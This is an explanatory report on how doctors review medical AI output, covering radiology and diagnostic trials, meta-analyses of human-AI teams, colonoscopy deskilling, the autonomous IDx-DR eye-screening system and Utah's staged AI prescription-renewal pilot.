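Reviewers also have to combine good advice with what they already know, which is difficult. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For some readings, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

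By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's prediction brought the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to it, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4 percent.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. AI predictions helped when the AI's confidence was high or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI's confidence was low or the radiologist was confident. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treat it as independent of their own reading, although both come partly from the same X-ray.

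An invented example shows how the second mistake can do harm. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by 6. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds at 6 to 9, a probability of 40 percent. The AI then flags the same shadow. If the flag is based on nothing else, it adds no information, and the probability is still 40 percent. But a radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence multiplies by 6 again and gets 36 to 9, or 80 percent. The patient may then have tests or treatment because the radiologist counted one shadow twice, even though neither the radiologist nor the AI misread the image.

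A simplified formula covers both mistakes:

final odds = initial odds × H × A^b

H is the factor from the radiologist's own reading, A is the factor the AI's prediction would deserve if it were independent, and b is the weight the radiologist gives that prediction. A radiologist who underweights the AI has a b below 1. In the example, b = 0.5 gives a probability of 62 percent, which is closer to the correct 40 percent but still too high. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would still leave radiologists better off with AI than without it. Accurate predictions can make radiologists perform worse only if they also treat overlapping evidence as independent.

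Giving AI advice too little weight is compatible with the result of the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong ratings too readily. People can underuse good advice and still follow bad advice, because they have trouble telling the two apart. The losses when the AI was unsure are a particular problem for the orange rule, because an unsure AI is more likely to be wrong, and that is when an independent human judgement should help most.

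Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to leave most cases either to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone. This supports the deferral designs described earlier, at least on accuracy. But the result depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes, and if they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

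### Human-AI pairs against the better of the two

The same pattern appears outside radiology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 percent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the orange rule requires. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies.

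Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations so that researchers can pool results from different tasks. A g of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
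| Pair compared with the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI improved people's performance on average, but people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 of the effect sizes, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The newer analysis agrees with the older, manual one, which makes a large mistake less likely.

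In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and slightly better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Approving a treatment or recalling a patient is a decision, so orange uses are the kind of task in which pairs did worse.

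Human-AI pairs outperformed both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on two tasks. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent. The results probably differ because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. As AI improves, it may outperform doctors on more medical decisions, and a doctor's involvement may then make the results worse.

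According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial by the same group, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but they took longer and were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI also helped physicians but did not make them clearly better than the AI.

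Some newer results look more optimistic because they compare people working with AI to people working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even when the AI was weaker than a typical person. A hospital choosing between human approval and full automation needs to know how a doctor and AI together compare with the AI alone.

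Defenders of the orange rule can reply that these studies measure average performance, while the rule exists to prevent rare, severe errors. A reviewer who rejects many good recommendations may still be worth having if she stops one that would kill a patient. This reasonable argument assumes that reviewers are better at catching severe errors than ordinary ones, which neither meta-analysis tests.

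### Do doctors lose the skill they need for checking?

The catch rate may also fall over time if doctors who work with AI lose practice at the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They tracked 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres, according to The Decoder, and compared the doctors' performance before and after AI became routine there.

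The share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The data are compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, according to an article on The Hospitalist. They found the drop especially notable because every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

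A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The link with AI remained when the analysis included patients' age and sex, but this corrects only for measured differences. A stronger design would also have followed, over the same months, similar endoscopists who never used AI.

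Critics also question whether a fall, if real, would mean that doctors had lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilot, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. This argument offers little reassurance about the orange rule, because one of those skills is noticing a growth that the AI has missed.

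In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. They also point out that if working with AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, trials that compare the same doctors with and without it may exaggerate its benefit. The study did not measure the catch rate, because it tested doctors with the AI switched off. Its results are a reason to suspect that experienced users catch fewer of the AI's misses, but nobody has yet shown this.

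### What helps reviewers catch more errors

Warning doctors about doubtful recommendations is one of the remedies with the best evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three other language models from different families.

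This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. It is unclear from the trial whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the gain, and the score does not measure how often physicians caught wrong advice. The traffic light is also AI output, so if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, they may give a wrong recommendation a green light, and physicians may then trust it more. There is less evidence that displaying the AI's own confidence helps, as it made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis.

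Evidence on explanations is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they followed the diagnosis 30 percent of the time. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 80 percent of the time.

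The list may have made the options look complete, so radiologists stopped thinking of others. But radiologists who saw a brief answer with little or no explanation followed wrong diagnoses only 31 percent of the time, so step-by-step reasoning did not noticeably raise the catch rate above that of a bare answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. In a separate experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, visual explanations did not undo the harm from systematically biased advice. The supportive-looking citations in Chanda and colleagues' study are another reason for caution, because the catch rate was lowest when they were shown.

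Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's gives them something to compare the advice with and leaves a record of disagreement. The German screening programme used a version of this with its safety-net alerts. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but they still stopped only a third of CORA's errors. They might have done even worse if they had seen the AI's answer first, but the study had no group who did. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. Committing early may therefore protect doctors from bad advice but make them slower to accept good advice.

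The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. The 44 physicians in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of it, although the study had no untrained group to show how much the training helped. A specific warning may work better than a general course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified images of invented tissue samples, and warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. It is not known whether this would work on doctors, who hear such warnings often.

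Doctors might also learn from seeing how their decisions turn out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis and found tentative signs that human–AI pairs did better when people received such feedback. Most of the experiments provided none, so the meta-analysis may underestimate what practised reviewers can do.

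Feedback can fail, however, when the AI's advice affects what doctors see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because in both groups 70 percent recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat.

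The 105 physicians in the final sample gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups, they rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. Because they treated the first group more often, they saw more recoveries in it, which seemed to confirm the label. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice that either.

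## Diabetic eye screening: an AI that decides without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without needing a clinician to interpret the images or confirm the result. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) that it was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work this way. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore.

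Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, and most people notice nothing until it is severe. Early treatment can prevent much of the damage, but lost sight may never return. Because a missed case can lead to irreversible harm, screening for it seems to belong in the orange zone.

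### From photograph to result

A staff member at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye. In the trial that led to the authorisation, the operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. The software first checks whether the photographs are clear enough. If they fail after three attempts, the operator gives the patient drops to widen the pupils and tries up to three more times.

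The software then produces one of three outputs. The required responses come from the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, and from Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*.

| Output | What the clinic should do | Who examines the eye next |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refer the patient | An eye specialist, who decides on treatment |
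| Negative for more than mild retinopathy | Test again in 12 months | Nobody until the next test |
| No result, because of poor images | Retest at once or refer | The software or an eye specialist |

Only a negative result, therefore, breaks the orange rule. A doctor may pass it on to the patient but has no separate reading of the photographs to check it against.

### The trial behind the authorisation

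The company, then called IDx, paid for the trial. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from it until the data were final. In 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no eye symptoms and had never been diagnosed with retinopathy.

After the AI test, a certified photographer widened each participant's pupils, took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina as the AI test had, and made a cross-sectional scan to look for swelling. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's result.

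The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 participants whom the centre had graded, or 96.1 percent.

| | Disease by the expert standard | No disease by the expert standard |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. The sensitivity target was 85 percent, and the data are compatible with a true figure as low as 81.8 percent. The software had missed disease in about one in 23 people with a negative result. That share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Most of the missed cases were less advanced. The software flagged all 16 people with the most severe form of retinopathy and 47 of the 51 whose disease threatened their sight.

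Human examiners miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye caught 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases, measured against the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough.

Getting a usable image can be much harder than it was in the trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, without using dilating drops or retaking rejected images. Only 63.4 percent of patients got a result. Failures were more common among older patients and those with small pupils or cataracts. The lack of drops and retakes probably explains much of the difference from the American trial, where nearly a quarter of participants had needed drops.

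When the software gave the German patients a result, it rated the disease as more severe than an ophthalmologist did in 41 percent of cases and as less severe in 4.8 percent. It erred mostly on the side of caution, but a clinic that also had to refer every patient without a result would save specialists little work.

### Do the reasons for accepting it hold up?

The FDA's decision depended as much on the screening process around the software as on its accuracy. The software looks for one disease and has a fixed set of outputs, so a single trial could measure how often it was wrong. That would be much harder for a system that gives free-form advice about any illness.

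Because of its narrow focus, the software can also miss other eye diseases. Eleven trial participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. The FDA required a warning that the software does not screen for glaucoma, but a patient who hears "negative" may still assume both eyes are healthy.

False alarms are fairly harmless because patients who test positive are referred to a specialist, who examines them before treating anything. People with diabetes should have a yearly eye examination anyway. But a correct positive result helps only if the patient sees the specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21. In the trial, 25 people tested positive with the AI, and only 16 of them saw a specialist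 within six months. A retina specialist's review of the images implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms.

Attendance was lower in a Tanzanian trial of 2,378 people, described in LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Among patients who needed a referral, 35.9 percent attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2 percent after standard screening. In a Rwandan trial, summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5 percent of patients attended when they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6 percent when they waited for a human grader. The speed of the result probably matters more here than the absence of a doctor.

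The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so repeat screening could catch cases the software had missed. The misses are unlikely to be random, though. If they were, a test that misses 13 percent of cases would miss the same person twice in a row less than 2 percent of the time. But in a separate study for the FDA, operators tested 24 people ten times each, and 23 of them got the same output every time the test produced a result. Someone whose early damage lies outside the photographed area may well get the same wrong result next year. Repeat screening helps mainly because the disease gets worse and becomes easier to detect.

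This protection fails if the patient does not come back. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports that 36 percent of people with type 2 diabetes in Denmark missed their recommended screening interval in 2023, and that an earlier study found 26.6 percent had no recorded screening in six years. In such patients a false negative can go unnoticed for years, with no symptoms to prompt another visit until their sight is failing. The FDA expected yearly eye examinations to catch some of the misses, but the software is most useful for people who skip those examinations. A human reader's misses would go unnoticed just as long, so a system that tracks patients and calls them back is a better remedy than human review. The FDA only instructs clinics to strongly encourage another test.

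The strongest reason is that many patients would otherwise go unscreened. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In Wolf and colleagues' trial, all 81 young people offered the AI test at their diabetes appointment completed it, while only 18 of the 82 referred to a specialist had an examination within six months.

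Of 100 people with the disease, 22 would reach a specialist at a 22 percent attendance rate. If all 100 took the AI test, it would flag about 87, and if 64 percent of those followed up, 56 would reach a specialist. This is a rough estimate, because it combines the software's accuracy in adults with attendance in a small trial of people aged 21 and under, for whom the FDA had not authorised the software. Still, the gain from testing more people is much larger than the loss from the software's misses.

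Evidence from routine care points the same way but is weaker, because clinics were not randomly assigned. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, eye testing rose 7.6 percentage points more at sites that adopted autonomous AI than at sites that did not, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*. Although US clinics have had a billing code for such tests since 2021, overall uptake is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5 percent of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023.

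Autonomy is harder to justify where people already get screened. England's programme screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, or 82.7 percent of those invited, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Up to three trained people grade the photographs. Researchers in England have evaluated AI as a first sorter, with people reviewing every positive result and a random 10 percent of the negatives. Most negatives would still go unreviewed, but the sample could reveal a fault. Eight systems tested on the same English screening records detected between 83.7 and 98.7 percent of the cases that needed referral, so a good trial of one product is little evidence that another works well.

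Digital Diagnostics states that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this contractual arrangement as exceptional. The arrangement means a primary care doctor does not have to answer for a reading she did not make and could not check. But the promise is about the performance of the algorithm, so it may not cover a clinic that forgets to send a referral.

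### Dividing cases by confidence

IDx-DR hands a case to a person when the photographs are poor, but not when the diagnosis is uncertain. Deferral systems also hand over uncertain cases. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Xi, 2026) reports that one such model, which detects swelling in the retina, was over 90 percent accurate in a real screening programme and flagged uncertain cases for a specialist.

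In a 2025 paper that makes the general case for such designs, Jia and colleagues propose assigning each case to AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician with AI, partly because AI and clinicians tend to make different mistakes. They also write that regulators had approved no device for autonomous use, which overlooks IDx-DR.

Their example is COBIx, a tool that examines biopsies from the large bowel, 30 to 40 percent of which are normal. They propose letting the AI report a biopsy by itself if it is confident that the tissue is normal and the doctor who took the sample also saw nothing abnormal. A pathologist would review every biopsy the AI called abnormal, however confident it was, because those decisions matter more. Biopsies on which the AI had low confidence would also go to a pathologist, who could ask to see its prediction.

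This works only if the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that the AI is right in 90 percent of the cases it scores at 0.9, for example. The chance of error in each case is then one minus the score, which can replace e in the earlier cost calculation. With an attentive reviewer and an irreversible loss of 100,000, review was worthwhile only when the error rate was above about 0.24 percent. The AI should therefore decide alone only when its score is above about 0.9976.

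Suppose the AI calls 1,000 biopsies normal, with the invented scores below and the same costs as before.

| Confidence | Biopsies | Expected errors | Review saves, per case | Review costs, per case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 400 | 0.4 | 50 | 120 | AI |
| 99% | 300 | 3 | 500 | 119 | Pathologist |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 10,000 | 100 | Pathologist |

Leaving the first 400 to the AI avoids about 48,000 in review costs and adds about 20,000 in expected losses, for a net gain of 28,000. Pathologists have 40 percent fewer biopsies to read, but their workload falls by less because the easy cases were the quickest.

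Jia and colleagues acknowledge that removing the easy cases could also harm clinicians' judgement. Trainees learn from normal samples, and a pathologist who rarely sees them may start to find disease where there is none. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on regulating medical devices, adds that people who step in only when a machine is unsure may come to trust it too much and stop paying attention.

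### When the AI is confident and wrong

A more basic objection is that the score may be least reliable when it matters most. Neural networks are often overconfident, including on inputs unlike their training data, and Jia and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on the best way to calculate confidence. If the 400 biopsies came from a new hospital where a score of 99.9 percent meant only 99 percent accuracy, the AI would make 4 errors instead of 0.4. Using it alone would then lose about 152,000 instead of gaining 28,000.

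One reply is to keep unfamiliar patients away from the AI. COBIx has not learned to recognise a rare complication of transplants, so patients who have had a transplant would go straight to a pathologist. The FDA similarly limited IDx-DR to adults with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy and to one model of camera, but restrictions like these work only for problems that somebody has foreseen.

COBIx's second safeguard is broader because it compares the AI's answer with separate evidence. If the AI classifies the biopsy as normal but the bowel looked abnormal to the doctor, a pathologist reviews the case even when the AI's confidence is high. This can catch an error that nobody predicted, provided the disease was visible during the examination.

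Hospitals can also test the score on their own patients before relying on it. To be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 0.24 percent, a hospital would need about 1,250 high-confidence cases in a row without an error, and it would have to repeat the test after a major software update. Random audits can find later problems, but slowly. If the AI wrongly cleared 1 percent of the patients it cleared, and people rechecked a tenth of those cases without missing any errors, they would find about one of the ten errors in every 1,000 cleared patients.

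## Prescription renewals in Utah: moving from human approval to AI decision

IDx-DR had to pass a trial before the FDA let it decide without a doctor. An AI service for prescription renewals in Utah instead began with a physician approving every case, and the plan is to withdraw the physicians in stages as results come in.

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI to renew about 190 medicines. The AI is run by Doctronic, a company that also offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. Each renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. The words "no doctor required" in Fortune's (2026) report on the launch describe the planned last stage, not the first.

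A renewal lets a patient keep taking a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. The danger is that something has changed since then. The state's agreement lists blood thinners, which can cause severe bleeding in a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer. Refusing a renewal can also do lasting harm, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. The agreement also lists vitamin D, for which wrongly approving or refusing a renewal usually matters little.

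### The rules that Utah waived

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an AI office that can waive state rules for a limited time so that companies can test their products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months, and the office can extend it once by up to 12 more.

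Under the agreement, the AI may authorise a pharmacist to dispense a renewal, and the state's licensing division will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also promises not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. In the later stages, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a physician who never looked at it. Doctronic's AI is also exempt from the duty of human telehealth providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but patients keep their right to sue.

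The waiver covers only state rules. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Some experts think the AI is a medical device that needs the FDA's attention. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

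The agreement sets out what should happen when a patient who is running out of a medicine, such as the common blood-pressure drug lisinopril, asks Doctronic for more.

She creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the name, medicine and dose from the picture and checks that the name is hers. If this fails, she gets an email address for technical support and has to renew her prescription elsewhere.

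Next, the software looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If a doctor has recently changed her dose, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the chatbot asks what she takes the medicine for, whether it is working and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illness, and any laboratory tests she should have had.

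The AI compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it can prepare a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, and in the later stages it sends the renewal directly to her pharmacy. It passes the case to a physician if her answers conflict, if the case exceeds preset limits on complexity, or if her condition suggests the medicine is causing problems. She can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

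The AI may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

These safeguards depend heavily on what the patient knows and remembers to mention. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient does not know that her last blood test showed failing kidneys, none of her answers will trigger a referral.

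In May, the state considered whether to require access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of access with the information that clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since a doctor at an urgent care clinic may not have the patient's full record either. But the AI may replace the patient's regular doctor, who often does have it.

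### Withdrawing the physicians in three stages

| Stage | Renewals covered | What physicians review | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone | The AI |
| Three | All later ones | 5 to 10 percent each month, afterwards | The AI |

The service leaves the orange zone between stages one and two. In stage two, the AI acts first, but a physician who reviews the case soon afterwards may still be able to phone the patient before she has taken many tablets. This makes stage two a loose form of human-on-the-loop oversight. In stage three, no one reviews most renewals unless the AI, the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician, so this stage is fully automated.

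Sources disagree about how patients are counted. The signed agreement sets thresholds of 250 patients and then 1,000 across the whole service, but Dinsmore and Nonalgorithmic both describe 250 for each group of medicines, which is much stricter. The agreement lists 192 medicines, so 250 patients in total would average 1.3 per medicine, and the service could reach stage two without a physician having reviewed any renewals for some medicines.

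The agreement also lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. In a letter to the medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised that stage two would not begin until the AI had shown "consistent safety" in stage one. Without a pass mark, outsiders can't easily tell whether the AI has met this condition.

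### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose physicians review n renewals and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate were p, the chance of that happening would be (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 250 clean cases, the AI could still be wrong in up to 1.2 percent of renewals, or one in 83. After 1,250, that limit falls to 0.24 percent, or one in 417.

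Whether this is good enough depends on the medicine. The earlier cost calculation gives an error rate below which review costs more than it saves, and the rule of three converts that rate into the number of error-free cases needed to support removing review. The losses in the table are invented. As before, the reviewer catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 1 percent of correct outputs, and each review costs 20.

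| Loss from a wrong renewal | Loss from a wrong refusal | Review stops paying below an error rate of | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9% | about 50 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.24% | about 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.024% | about 12,500 |

For a vitamin, 250 clean cases are more than enough, but a blood thinner probably needs far more, and even 1,250 may be too few. If the same number applies to every group of medicines, physicians review some renewals for longer than necessary and stop reviewing others too early.

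The table also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss half, the true error rate could be as high as 2.4 percent even after 250 apparently clean cases, and the numbers in the last column double. The experiments with wrong AI advice suggest that missing half would not be unusual.

Rare, severe harm is the hardest to rule out. If one renewal in 2,000 seriously injured the patient, there would still be a 54 percent chance of seeing no such case in 1,250 renewals. At 100,000 renewals a year, the same rate would injure about 50 people annually. Physicians who checked 5 to 10 percent of those renewals would see only three to five of the cases, and would have to recognise them. Monthly sampling is better at finding common faults. If a software update made the AI wrong in 2 percent of renewals, a sample of 500 would contain about ten errors.

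Doctronic or the state could test the system on thousands of invented patients, including some who ask for a blood thinner and mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. This would put nobody at risk and would cover dangers that rarely appear in 1,250 real requests. But the tests would cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and invented patients may describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones.

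### The first nine months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They thought 31 percent of the referrals were overcautious.

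If the AI had acted alone, it would have sent about 6.5 percent of all requests to the pharmacy even though a physician would have asked for more information. Most of those patients would probably have come to no harm, because the missing test might well have been normal, but the renewal process exists largely to catch the exceptions.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by about the third month. The company rated every disagreement between its AI and the physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to hurt ordinary users.

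Nonalgorithmic reports that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, covering January to September, which the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter at most. The state's earlier data showed 72 percent. The two percentages may measure different things, since some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list. Either way, the service has so far done less of the work than its promoters hoped.

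It also has little experience to build on. If the "groups" of medicines are the nine classes in the agreement's list, stage one requires 2,250 reviewed renewals. At fewer than 600 every nine months, that would take more than 33 months.

Doctronic says that its AI agrees with human doctors 97 percent of the time and that there have been no adverse events. These are the company's own figures, and the state was still reviewing the data in the autumn with help from ten volunteer clinicians. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because Doctronic's physicians see the information that the AI has gathered. If the chatbot fails to ask about an ulcer, the physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong.

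The absence of adverse events is limited evidence of safety. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the rule of three allows for harm to one patient in 200, even if Doctronic heard about every case. It may not have, because a patient who bleeds goes to a hospital rather than to Doctronic, and the agreement requires the company to report only the harm it becomes aware of. Physicians were also still reviewing every renewal in July, so the safety record for at least the first six months reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians, most of whom stage three would remove.

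Reviewers also flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on these. That is more than 2 percent if they reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, or about 0.6 percent if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. A safety concern does not necessarily lead to harm, but the rule of three no longer applies to the pilot because it requires a run with no errors. Thirteen errors in 600 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.4 percent.

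### The medical board's objections

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), who had learned of the pilot only after it was live, asked the state on 20 April to suspend it immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this review, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made a similar case in May and rejected the idea that renewals are low-risk paperwork.

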